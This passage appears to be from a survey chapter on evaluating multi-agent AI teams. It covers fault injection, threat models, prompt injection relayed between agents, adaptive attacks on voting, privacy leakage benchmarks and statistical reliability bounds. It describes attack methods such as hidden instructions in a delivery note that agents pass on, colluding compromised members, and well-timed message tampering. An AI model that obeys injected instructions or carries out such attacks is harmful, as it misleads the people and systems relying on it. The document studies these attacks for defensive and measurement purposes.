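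Of these experiments on language models, this comes closest to a certified bound, but it bounds only the score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They tested only teams of seven or nine agents, with one type of lying agent and no tools. More links would allow a team to tolerate more bad neighbours, but each agent would have to read more text.

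### What injected faults leave unknown

Fault injection measures how likely a failure is once a fault has occurred. To decide whether a remedy is worth its price, the hospital also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If each run has at most one fault, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure through a fault})=\sum_f \Pr(f)\,\Pr(\text{failure}\mid f)$$

The experiments measure how often teams fail when a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur. Zhou and colleagues' sequential teams failed in about 97% of the runs with a fault. If such faults occurred in one run in 10,000, they would cause roughly that share of all runs to fail, and a second path might not be worth building. If they occurred in one run in 20, they would cause nearly 5% of all runs to fail.

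When Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself, for example by delaying or dropping packets, 36.0% of the runs showed none of the symptoms they were tracking, since ordinary software often repairs such faults before they affect an agent. Counting network problems therefore would not show how often the symptoms occur in practice, which has to be measured in a system in use.

It is harder to predict how a system will handle faults that nobody injected. Li and colleagues found that robustness to one disturbance was a poor guide to robustness to another. Combinations of faults are also mostly untested. Huang and colleagues, for instance, introduced one faulty agent at a time to keep the effects separate, but a power cut in a hospital could silence two robots and the lift together. Experimenters can also inject only the faults they have thought of. Engineers who left glass doors out of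 the simulator would have had no reason to inject a reflection, so such a test would probably have missed the problem with the glass door.

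## Attack and leakage tests for security and privacy

A glass door can accidentally cause an error in a robot's map. A thief who knew about this weakness could use a mirror to cause the same error and send a robot carrying morphine down an empty corridor. The probability of the attack is harder to estimate than that of the accident, because a thief chooses the time and place and will repeat whatever worked before.

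Security means confidentiality, integrity and availability in the presence of an attacker. In the hospital, a stolen list of patients' medicines is a loss of confidentiality. A forged order that sends morphine to the wrong cupboard is a loss of integrity, and a flood of fake requests that keeps the robots from real ones is a loss of availability. Privacy overlaps with confidentiality, but a system can also violate privacy without being attacked, when an agent passes on more information than the recipient needs.

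### Threat models

No system is secure against everyone, since an administrator who holds every password can divert any delivery. A security measurement therefore needs a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the team gives any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the team gives the answer the attacker chose. They also vary whether the attacker knows what the honest agents answered, how the manager agent combines the answers, and which language model the manager uses. Few real attackers would know all three, but testing one who does gives an idea of the worst that a less informed attacker could achieve.

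*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, distinguishes four types of attacker by their access. An external attacker controls only material that the team reads, such as a supplier's web page. A user-level attacker has an ordinary account, such as a nurse's. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the server that carries their messages.

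The attacker's budget covers the number of attempts, the computing power, and how conspicuous the attack may be. Suppose a visitor with ten tries at the hospital's request form succeeds 2% of the time. That figure is almost no help in estimating the success rate of a contractor who has copied the robots' neural networks and can alter their messages for a week.

### What a team adds to be attacked

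A single language model is already vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model was only meant to read. A team offers an attacker more to work with:

- Messages: an attacker can read, alter or block them without controlling any agent.
- Shared memory: a false entry can mislead agents that never dealt with the attacker, and it remains after the attacker has gone.
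- A compromised member: an agent from an untrustworthy supplier can send whatever answers its owner likes, and several such agents can collude.
- Trust between agents: an agent may act on a colleague's request that it would refuse from a stranger. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, distinguish spoofing, which means faking an identity or credentials, from impersonation, which means actively posing as a particular agent or user.

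These weaknesses can combine. Yang and colleagues describe an attack in which outside content enters a team and honest agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email. Each step looks legitimate to the agent that takes it. In the hospital, a supplier's delivery note might contain a hidden instruction, which one agent includes in its summary for the dispatcher. The dispatcher trusts the summary and sends a robot. To discover the attack, someone would have to trace the instruction back to the supplier, who had no authority to give it.

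An attack that works on a team might work just as well on one agent, so testing it on a single agent too helps show whether it exploits teamwork. Yang and colleagues examined 44 security evaluations of language-model teams. This comparison would have been informative in 21 of them, but only six included it. Team membership stayed fixed in 42 of the 44, so there is little evidence about what happens when an unfamiliar agent joins.

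### How to measure an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *DUMA-Bench* (2026) defines as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of successful attacks}}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

Researchers count different events as successes when they calculate attack success rates. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) proposes three levels of success. A forged order might change what the dispatcher writes (model compromise), change which robot it sends (agent compromise), or get morphine out of the pharmacy (system impact). Each level is usually harder to reach than the one before, so the same set of attacks can have three quite different success rates.

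An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per run. If an attack succeeds on 5% of messages and a run contains 20 messages, at least one attack succeeds in $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$ of runs, assuming the attempts are independent. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations calculated a success rate, and Yang and colleagues warn that 60% in one may refer to a different event from 60% in another.

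A low rate can be ambiguous too, because it does not show whether the language model recognised the malicious content or the surrounding software blocked the action (*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, 2026). The hospital would want to know which, because replacing the model might remove the first kind of protection but not the second.

Attackers can also try again. *DUMA-Bench* therefore estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials. If it succeeded in $c$ out of $n$ trials, the estimate is

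$$\widehat{\text{pass}}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeded in 8 trials out of 10 has an estimated 47% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

A dispatcher that rejected every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure how well the team does its job. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists as measures performance without an attack, performance during one, and the fall in the attack success rate when a defence is switched on. The drawbacks of a defence include extra time and computing, and any work the team no longer completes when nobody is attacking it.

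In a team, it also matters how far an attack spreads. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied agents that keep notes in files and exchange messages in pairs. An agent counted as infected if its files reflected the planted idea and contained directives likely to make it pass the idea on. Infected agents then talked to new ones, and at the third step of one chain, about 16% of the new agents became infected. If the infection probability is $p$ at every step, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent interacts with more than $1/p$ others, which is about six for $p=0.16$. To measure spread without doing harm, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five and counted how many agents repeated it.

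### Altered messages in a learned team

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked teams of simulated agents that had learned to navigate, hunt prey or cross junctions. They assumed a powerful attacker who knew the agents' neural networks completely and could slightly alter the messages sent to one agent at a time.

The largest task had up to 20 vehicles and four junctions, and each vehicle could only stop or go. The table shows results for vehicles that shared everything they observed, with attacks in about half the time steps. The methods differ in how the attacker chose which vehicle to attack and when. Two use the vehicle's own estimates of how good each action is.

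| How the attacker chose the victim and the moment | Attacks that changed the victim's action | Collisions | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest estimate | 100% | 0.16 | −29.4 |
| Difference between highest and lowest estimate | 96% | 15.23 | −188.7 |
| New method | 99% | 18.03 | −218.4 |

The ratio method had a perfect attack success rate but caused almost no collisions. It altered messages in the same way as the difference method, so the gap in their results must come from which vehicle each attacked and when. A vehicle on an empty road can stop or go without consequence, which makes changing its decision harmless and probably also easy. The difference method picks moments when, by the vehicle's own estimate, the decision matters.

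Teams that had learned to communicate with a code of only four messages were much harder to disrupt. In the same task, the worst attack caused 0.67 collisions, compared with 0.16 without an attack. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to the attacks tried. In the navigation task, some attacks improved the team's reward, which suggests that its policies were not very good. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines their assumption that the agents were well trained.

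### Attackers who adapt

A tester who had tried only the ratio method would have declared the traffic team secure. A fixed set of attacks can miss the most harmful one, just as a random sample of disturbances can, and an average success rate can hide it. Overlooking the most harmful attack matters more in security, because an attacker can search for the one attack that works and use it every time. Developers can also adjust a defence until it stops every attack in a published collection, which makes the collection gradually less informative.

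An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. Wang and colleagues built one for teams in which a manager gives the same subtask to several agents and combines their answers. Earlier attacks did not take into account how the answers were combined, so a team that withstood them might still be vulnerable to a better-prepared attacker. In the new attack, the attacker tries out malicious answers on a copy of the team and uses the results to improve them. Against existing methods of combining answers, the attack's success rate reached 100% in some settings.

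Their proposed defence converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selects the answer most similar to a sufficiently large group of the others. It withstood every attack they tried, including versions designed to defeat it. They also proved limits on how far an attacker can move the selected answer away from the correct one or towards the attacker's own.

The proof is stronger evidence than the tests because it does not depend on anyone having thought of the right attack. However, it concerns similarity of meaning, and "5 mg of morphine" is very similar to "50 mg of morphine". The defence also requires most agents in the group to be honest and to agree with one another. If the honest agents share a language model, they may agree on a mistake.

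### Attacks on language-model teams

Language-model teams have done poorly in broad tests, though the results need careful interpretation. In *TrinityGuard*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 300 automatically generated teams for 20 types of risk, using both prepared attacks and attacks that a language model wrote for each target. On average, the teams passed 7.1% of the tests. They passed 6.8% of those aimed at single agents, 13.2% of those aimed at communication and 1.3% of those that concerned the whole team.

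A language model judged whether each test was passed, and the researchers leave a systematic study of its accuracy to later work. Scores this close to zero are also of little use for comparing designs. The tests were more informative where some teams passed. Among four ready-made example systems, a research team whose agents review one another's findings passed 6 of 8 tests for hallucination, a very small sample, while none of the others passed more than one.

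*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports that 79.9% of 1,983 attacks on language-model systems succeeded, counting an attack as successful if at least one piece of protected information leaked. The paper concludes that attacks raise the risk well above the level without an attacker, but its figures for messages between agents do not support this. Protected information appeared in those messages in 69.3% of runs with no attack, 70.6% with weak attacks and 66.3% with strong ones. Most of the successful attacks may therefore have coincided with leaks that would have happened anyway. An attack success rate needs to be compared with the leak rate when there is no attack, just as fault injection needs an undisturbed run for comparison.

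### Differential privacy

If so much leaks without an attacker, a definition of privacy has to cover ordinary operation. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

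$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the result depends on any one person. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result can multiply or divide an observer's odds about that person by at most $e^\varepsilon$, whatever the observer already knew.

Suppose each of the three hospital robots publishes a yes-or-no answer about whether a patient receives cancer treatment. Each robot gives the true answer with probability $3/4$ and the false one with probability $1/4$. A "yes" is three times as likely if the patient receives treatment as if the patient doesn't, so $e^\varepsilon=3$ and $\varepsilon=\ln3\approx1.1$. If the robots choose their random errors independently, the values of $\varepsilon$ add and the factors $e^\varepsilon$ multiply. The last column shows how sure an observer could become after starting with a 10% suspicion.

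| Answers published | Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | $\ln 3$ | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | $\ln 9$ | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | $\ln 27$ | 27 | 75% |

The observer reaches 75% only if all three robots answer "yes". With two "yes" answers and one "no", the odds change by a factor of 3. Checking each agent's privacy separately is not enough, because three robots that each meet a limit of 3 can together shift the odds by a factor of 27.

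To keep the total at 3, each robot could use $\varepsilon=(\ln3)/3$, but it would then tell the truth only 59% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Less accuracy is lost if one robot produces a noisy answer and the others repeat it, since copies of an answer reveal nothing new.

### Learning from shared information

Differential privacy is most useful when agents learn from many people's data. In distributed learning, several devices or organisations train a system together, and can do so without sending all their data to one place. *Trusted AI in Multiagent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels of sharing. The table applies them to a group of hospitals that want to improve their robots together.

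| What each hospital shares | Example | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Ward records without names | A patient's identity, if someone links the records to another dataset |
| Models | Updates to a neural network trained on camera images | Approximate copies of the images, or whether a certain image was among them |
| Knowledge | Relationships between ward, time of day and medicine | Facts about the few patients on a small ward |
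| Results | Forecasts of tomorrow's deliveries | Hints about the patient behind an unusual forecast |

In federated learning, the best-known version of the second level, a central server combines the updates and sends the improved model back. Ma and colleagues note that an update cannot contain more information than the data used to compute it. It may still contain enough for an attacker to reconstruct the data approximately, especially if the hospitals do not protect the network's structure and parameters, so keeping the images inside the hospital is not enough to keep them private. Adding noise to the updates can give a differential privacy guarantee, but usually makes the model less accurate.

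### Contextual integrity

Adding noise to information doesn't help when the recipient needs the exact facts. A robot has to know which ward a medicine is for, and the pharmacist has to know the dose. Privacy then depends on who receives which information. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in a way that fits the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a physician to see but not a bank's loan officer.

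To test this, someone has to write down the norms. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave each task a set $V$ of sensitive fields and a smaller set $A\subseteq V$ that the task requires. A leak occurs if any field in $V$ but not in $A$ appears in a message, a memory entry or the final output. A typical task had 29 sensitive fields and required three of them. Experts in healthcare, finance, law and business decided which fields were necessary, and mostly agreed.

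The same event can violate one definition and satisfy the other. If the dispatcher tells the pharmacist a patient's exact diagnosis, the disclosure violates differential privacy for any reasonable $\varepsilon$ but may be appropriate. A hospital could also give an advertiser differentially private statistics about its patients' mental health, which many patients would consider a betrayal.

### Leaks that the final output does not show

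*AgentLeak* ran 1,000 tasks on each of five language models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

| Where protected information appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
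| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Using two agents made the final output cleaner but increased the total number of runs with a leak. In 2,076 runs, protected information leaked internally although the final output was clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as 41.7% of violations, but it is 41.7% of all runs and about 60% of runs with a leak. An audit that reads only final outputs would therefore miss more than the researchers suggest. These hidden leaks occurred in 62.4% of all runs on healthcare tasks and 24.6% of those on corporate tasks.

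El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary sharing of private data between parts of the same system as a leak, even if no outsider sees it. They accept that this exposure differs from actual harm, but data protection law requires organisations to limit internal sharing, and messages end up in logs that contractors or intruders may read. Counting it seems right for the hospital, where a robot needs to know the ward but not the diagnosis, and where a maintenance company might download the robots' logs. However, the 68.8% figure measures unnecessary sharing, and the rate at which outsiders learn patients' secrets should be far lower.

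Adding agents to a system adds potential recipients of leaked information. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran the same 485 tasks with six arrangements of agents. The share of tasks with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. With no attacker, information reached agents outside the original pair in 35.3% of tasks when seven agents formed a star, 44.1% when all seven could talk to one another, and 49.9% when they formed a hierarchy. In fully connected teams, increasing the number of agents from four to ten made almost no difference. For the same arrangement of agents, leakage differed 150-fold depending on the software used to run the team.

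Longer conversations also increase leakage. Sharma and colleagues simulated 4,410 pairings of two agents that each knew personal facts about a different user. Leakage was up to three times as high after six turns as after one. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that agents were most likely to reveal protected information when someone asked them to confirm it. They did so in 25.9% of turns with such a request, compared with less than 3% of turns of any other kind.

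### What it costs to prevent leaks

Filtering the final output is not enough to prevent leaks inside the system. In a smaller test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, an output filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Telling the agents to respect privacy cut output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%. A filter on internal messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received information they needed.

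Sharma and colleagues found a similar conflict when comparing models. The model that shared the most necessary facts, 45.6% of them, also leaked 4.7% of the inappropriate ones. Another model leaked only 0.8% but shared 24.5% of the necessary facts. These leakage rates look much lower than those of *AgentLeak* because they count facts instead of runs. If a user has 100 facts that the other agent should not learn, a rate of 4.7% means nearly five leaked facts per conversation. Sharma and colleagues conclude that usefulness and leakage are structurally linked in current systems, though they tested only seven fairly small models from two families.

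A filter that takes the recipient into account can weaken that link. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that removing every sensitive item from messages reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of the information that recipients were entitled to. Their own filter, which first checks whether the recipient may have the item, reduced disclosure to 29.25% and let through 94.1% of the permitted information. In 95.5% of the remaining disclosures, the filter had failed to recognise the sensitive information, so better rules about recipients would not have helped. Such information can be hard to recognise because agents often paraphrase, and a message can make a diagnosis obvious without naming it.

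## Statistical tests of reliability

The most direct way to measure how often the hospital's dispatcher fails in ordinary use is to give it many ordinary requests and count the failures. Fault injection and attack tests do not measure this rate. The count is informative only if the requests resemble those the dispatcher will receive, and a small number of requests proves very little.

### Failure on demand

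A demand is one complete request, such as a nurse's message asking for a blood sample to go to the laboratory. The probability of failure on demand, $\theta$, is the chance that the system fails on a demand picked at random from those it meets in use. Engineers use it for systems that act only when something calls on them, such as the protection systems of nuclear power stations. If demands are independent, the system's reliability over the next $N$ of them is

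$$R(N)=(1-\theta)^N$$

If the dispatcher fails on one request in a thousand and receives 300 requests a day, its chance of getting through a day without a failure is $0.999^{300}\approx74\%$, and through a week about 12%.

The words "picked at random from those it meets in use" are why $\theta$ needs an operational profile. If a share $p_k$ of demands is of kind $k$, and the system fails on that kind with probability $\theta_k$, then

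$$\theta=\sum_k p_k\,\theta_k$$

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how much the shares can matter. By their figures, GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on an easy reading test and 55% on a harder one. If one task in ten is of the harder kind, it fails on 13% of tasks, and if nine in ten are, it fails on 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both tests, so the same change only moves its failure rate from 11% to 15%. (The paper elsewhere ranks GPT-4o second best on the harder test, which contradicts the 55%, so the example is a better guide to the arithmetic than to the model.)

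Their method, HIP-LLM, estimates $\theta$ for a single language model from test results, a profile and a range of prior opinions. They had no records of real use, so they set the profile by the sizes of their test collections, which made 85% of tasks reasoning and 15% programming. They say this substitute is unsuitable for real deployments. They also assume that every task starts in a fresh session and exclude agents whose later tasks depend on memory or earlier tool use, which leaves out much of what a team of agents does.

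In a team, each agent's demands come partly from the other agents. Replacing the dispatcher therefore changes the robots' profile, and their old test results may no longer apply.

When $\theta$ is uncertain, putting its average into the formula for $R(N)$ is also wrong. Suppose a dispatcher's failure rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2% per demand. The average rate is 1%, which would give a 37% chance of 100 demands without a failure. The correct figure is the average of the chances in the two cases, $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0.98^{100}\approx57\%$.

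### How many tests a claim takes

Suppose the dispatcher handles $n$ independent test requests without a failure. If its true failure probability were $\theta$, a clean result like this would have had probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\theta$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$\theta_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no cases of a complication in more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

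Inverting the rule gives the amount of failure-free testing a claim requires. The table assumes 300 requests a day for the dispatcher and continuous operation for the claim stated in hours.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a single failure | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands | 1 day |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 10 days |
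| At least a 90% chance of a whole year without failure | 3.1 million demands | 28 years |
| At most $10^{-8}$ failures per hour | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |

Testing a thousand identical machines in parallel would cut the last figure to 34 years. Aviation certification is stricter still, aiming for a probability of catastrophic failure below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Testing to that standard would take ten times as long.

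These are the best cases. A single failure during the tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the claim of one failure in 1,000 would then need about 4,700 demands. Repeating ten requests 300 times each does not amount to 3,000 independent tests, because a dispatcher that misreads one of the ten may misread it every time. The count also applies to only one version of the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise retesting whatever is affected by a change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. If a hospital updates its dispatcher every month and collects 9,000 demands between updates, it can support no claim stronger than one failure in 3,000.

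Statistical testing is therefore well suited to moderate claims about frequent events, like late samples. A claim that a robot will almost never crush someone needs other evidence as well, such as a proof about the robots' braking.

### Three dispatchers that vote

One way to lower the failure rate is to run three copies of the dispatcher and use the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy fails on 10% of demands. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is

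$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=2.8\%$$

The gain is this large only if the voter, the program that compares the answers, never fails. A voter might, for example, treat "north lift" and "lift N" as different answers. If the voter fails on 5% of demands, the whole system fails on $0.05+0.95\times0.028\approx7.7\%$. Adding more copies cannot reduce the failure rate below the voter's 5%.

The assumption that failures are independent is the other weak point. Three copies of one model share their training, their prompt and often their sources, just as the hospital's robots share a simulator without glass doors. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Reliability engineers describe this with a common-cause model, in which a fraction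 $\gamma$ of each copy's failures comes from a shared cause that makes all three fail at once, and the remaining failures are independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | System fails, perfect voter | System fails, voter fails on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| A tenth | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| A quarter | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| Half | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| All | 10.0% | 14.5% |

If all failures are shared and the voter is perfect, the three copies fail on 10% of demands, the same as one copy. With the imperfect voter, three copies already fail more often than one when half of their failures are shared.

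When agents work in a chain and each has to succeed, shared failures make the chain more reliable than independent failures would. Three agents that each fail on 1% of demands would all succeed on 97% of demands if they failed independently, but on 99% if they always failed on the same demands. Assuming independence when agents share failures therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain, although it overestimates that of a vote.

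A majority vote among agents of unequal reliability can also fail more often than the best agent alone. If one dispatcher fails on 1% of demands and two others each fail on 20%, independently, the vote fails on 4.3%, mostly because the two weaker dispatchers outvote the better one.

### A vote on chemical hazards

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM from one model to a team. Their method has five steps:

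1. Sort the demands into kinds and estimate each kind's share from a log of use. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged demands are of kind $k$, the share lies between $m_k/(M+s)$ and $(m_k+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ is the weight of prior opinion. With $s=2$, ten demands out of 50 give a share between 19% and 23%.
2. Test each agent on each kind of demand. Combine the results with many different prior opinions, and keep the lowest and highest estimates of the agent's failure probability as a range.
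3. Write down which combinations of failures make the whole system fail, including a failure of the voter.
4. Calculate the system's failure probability from the low ends of the agents' ranges, and again from the high ends.
5. Average over the kinds of demand according to the profile, and work out the reliability over the next $N$ demands.

They tried it on a pipeline that looks up a substance on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns its official hazard statements. The last agent in the pipeline reads images of the page. The researchers built three versions of this agent on different models, and a voter kept each hazard statement that a majority of them reported. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official list exactly. Each version processed nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 runs. Server errors invalidated three of them.

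No agent failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The agents' performance differed clearly on the other seven, which have several statements each. The researchers assumed a profile in which 80% of demands are of this harder kind.

| System | Failures on the harder kind | Range for failure on demand | Range for reliability over 10 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent (GPT-5-mini) | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
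| Middle agent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Worst agent (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 30 of 70 | 34–38% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, from its own results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

The vote did much better than the middle agent but not clearly better than the best one. The calculated range assumes that the agents are independent and that the voter fails on 0.1% of demands. If the voter failed on 5%, the range would rise to 8.3–10.8%, which would remove most of the advantage over the middle agent. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that designers should compare a voting team with its best member instead of its average one. This is sound advice when the best member is known, but a hospital that doesn't know which agent is best may still want the vote because it protects against picking the worst.

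The vote failed only once, when one agent's reply never arrived, a possibility the calculation left out. The voter then required the remaining two replies to agree, but one of them had omitted a statement. When all three replies arrived, the vote corrected every individual failure. The rule for handling a missing reply therefore deserves as much testing as the vote itself.

All of these ranges are probably too narrow, because they reflect differences between prior opinions but not chance variation in the sample, and because the calculation treats ten runs on one substance as ten independent demands. The best agent had no failures in 90 runs. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3.3% on its failure rate. If only the nine substances count as independent, the exact formula gives 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues repeated their own analysis by substance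 and obtained 0.4–34% for the best agent, 12–42% for the middle one and 5–41% for the calculated vote. These ranges overlap so much that the data cannot show whether the vote or the best agent is more reliable. The researchers also chose the nine substances ad hoc, so they are not a random sample of any larger population.

The data are equally weak evidence about common causes. If the middle and worst agents had failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, the middle agent's failures all came from one substance and the worst agent's from three others. With seven substances, the probability of no overlap by chance is four in seven. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of how to calculate a team's reliability from tests of its members, and the method would be much more informative with a few hundred substances.

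### How errors grow under different team designs

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They tested nine models (eight on two of the sets), for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and task set. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less than an agent working alone.

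They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator limit this to 4.4 times. These figures come from an analysis of the text the agents produced while working, and estimate how much extra work resulted from coordination failures. The ratio of failed tasks, which can be calculated from the reported success rates, is far smaller. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have less than twice as many failures.

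| Design | Tasks solved | Failed tasks relative to a single agent | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, which is also higher than their success rates imply. On average, only the independent agents did noticeably worse than a single agent. The debating agents solved slightly more tasks than a single agent, even though their reported amplification was 7.8. Amplification is therefore a poor measure of how often a team fails.

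The study's statistical model supports this reading. Amplification had no significant effect on success by itself, though it did in combination with single-agent performance. The researchers also gave each design one amplification value for all six task sets. With only five different values, the model can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the designs.

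The poor result for independent agents is weak evidence against voting, because these teams did not vote. A program joined their answers without comparing them, so any agent's mistake could end up in the combined answer.

The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, where agents could look into different matters at the same time, teams with a coordinator solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents solved 34.9%. Even independent agents, whose answers nobody compared, solved 57% more of these tasks than single agents did. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, coordinated teams solved 28.2% and single agents solved 56.8%. If a company had only these two kinds of task, the coordinated team would be more reliable only if at least slightly more than half of those tasks were financial. An average that weights the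 six task sets equally represents a mix of tasks that probably no company has.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Of their results, this one held up best when they accounted for having only six task sets. It is still only a tendency, since debating agents did slightly better than single agents that already solved 63% of a set of office tasks.

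### Measuring agents without an operational profile

The operational profile is often unknown for an agent that may receive any request in ordinary language. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability cannot yet be applied to such agents, because it also requires an agreed definition of failure and stated operating conditions. They instead measure how an agent behaves when it repeats tasks or encounters small changes. They call what they measure "reliability", but acknowledge that it overlaps with Laprie's "dependability".

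Their twelve metrics fall into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and costs across repeated runs | $\frac1T\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats, or reworded instructions | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}/\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}},\,1)$ |
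| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success (three metrics) | $1-\frac1T\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2$ |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | $1-v\,w$ |

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$. For result $i$, $c_i$ is the agent's confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The share of tasks with a violation is $v$, and the average severity of the violations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is $w$.

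The consistency formula distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose one dispatcher always handles the same six of ten test requests correctly and always fails on the other four, while another has a 60% chance of success on each. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of $(2\times0.6-1)^2=0.04$. The first is easier to work with because staff can learn which requests to handle themselves. But a dispatcher that failed every time would also score 1, so consistency means little unless it is reported with accuracy.

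The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the violations that matter most are rare, and an average would hide them. For example, an agent that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 on the three dimensions has an average of 0.77. If it causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks, its safety score is 0.99, and including that score would raise its average to 0.82. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

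They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults.

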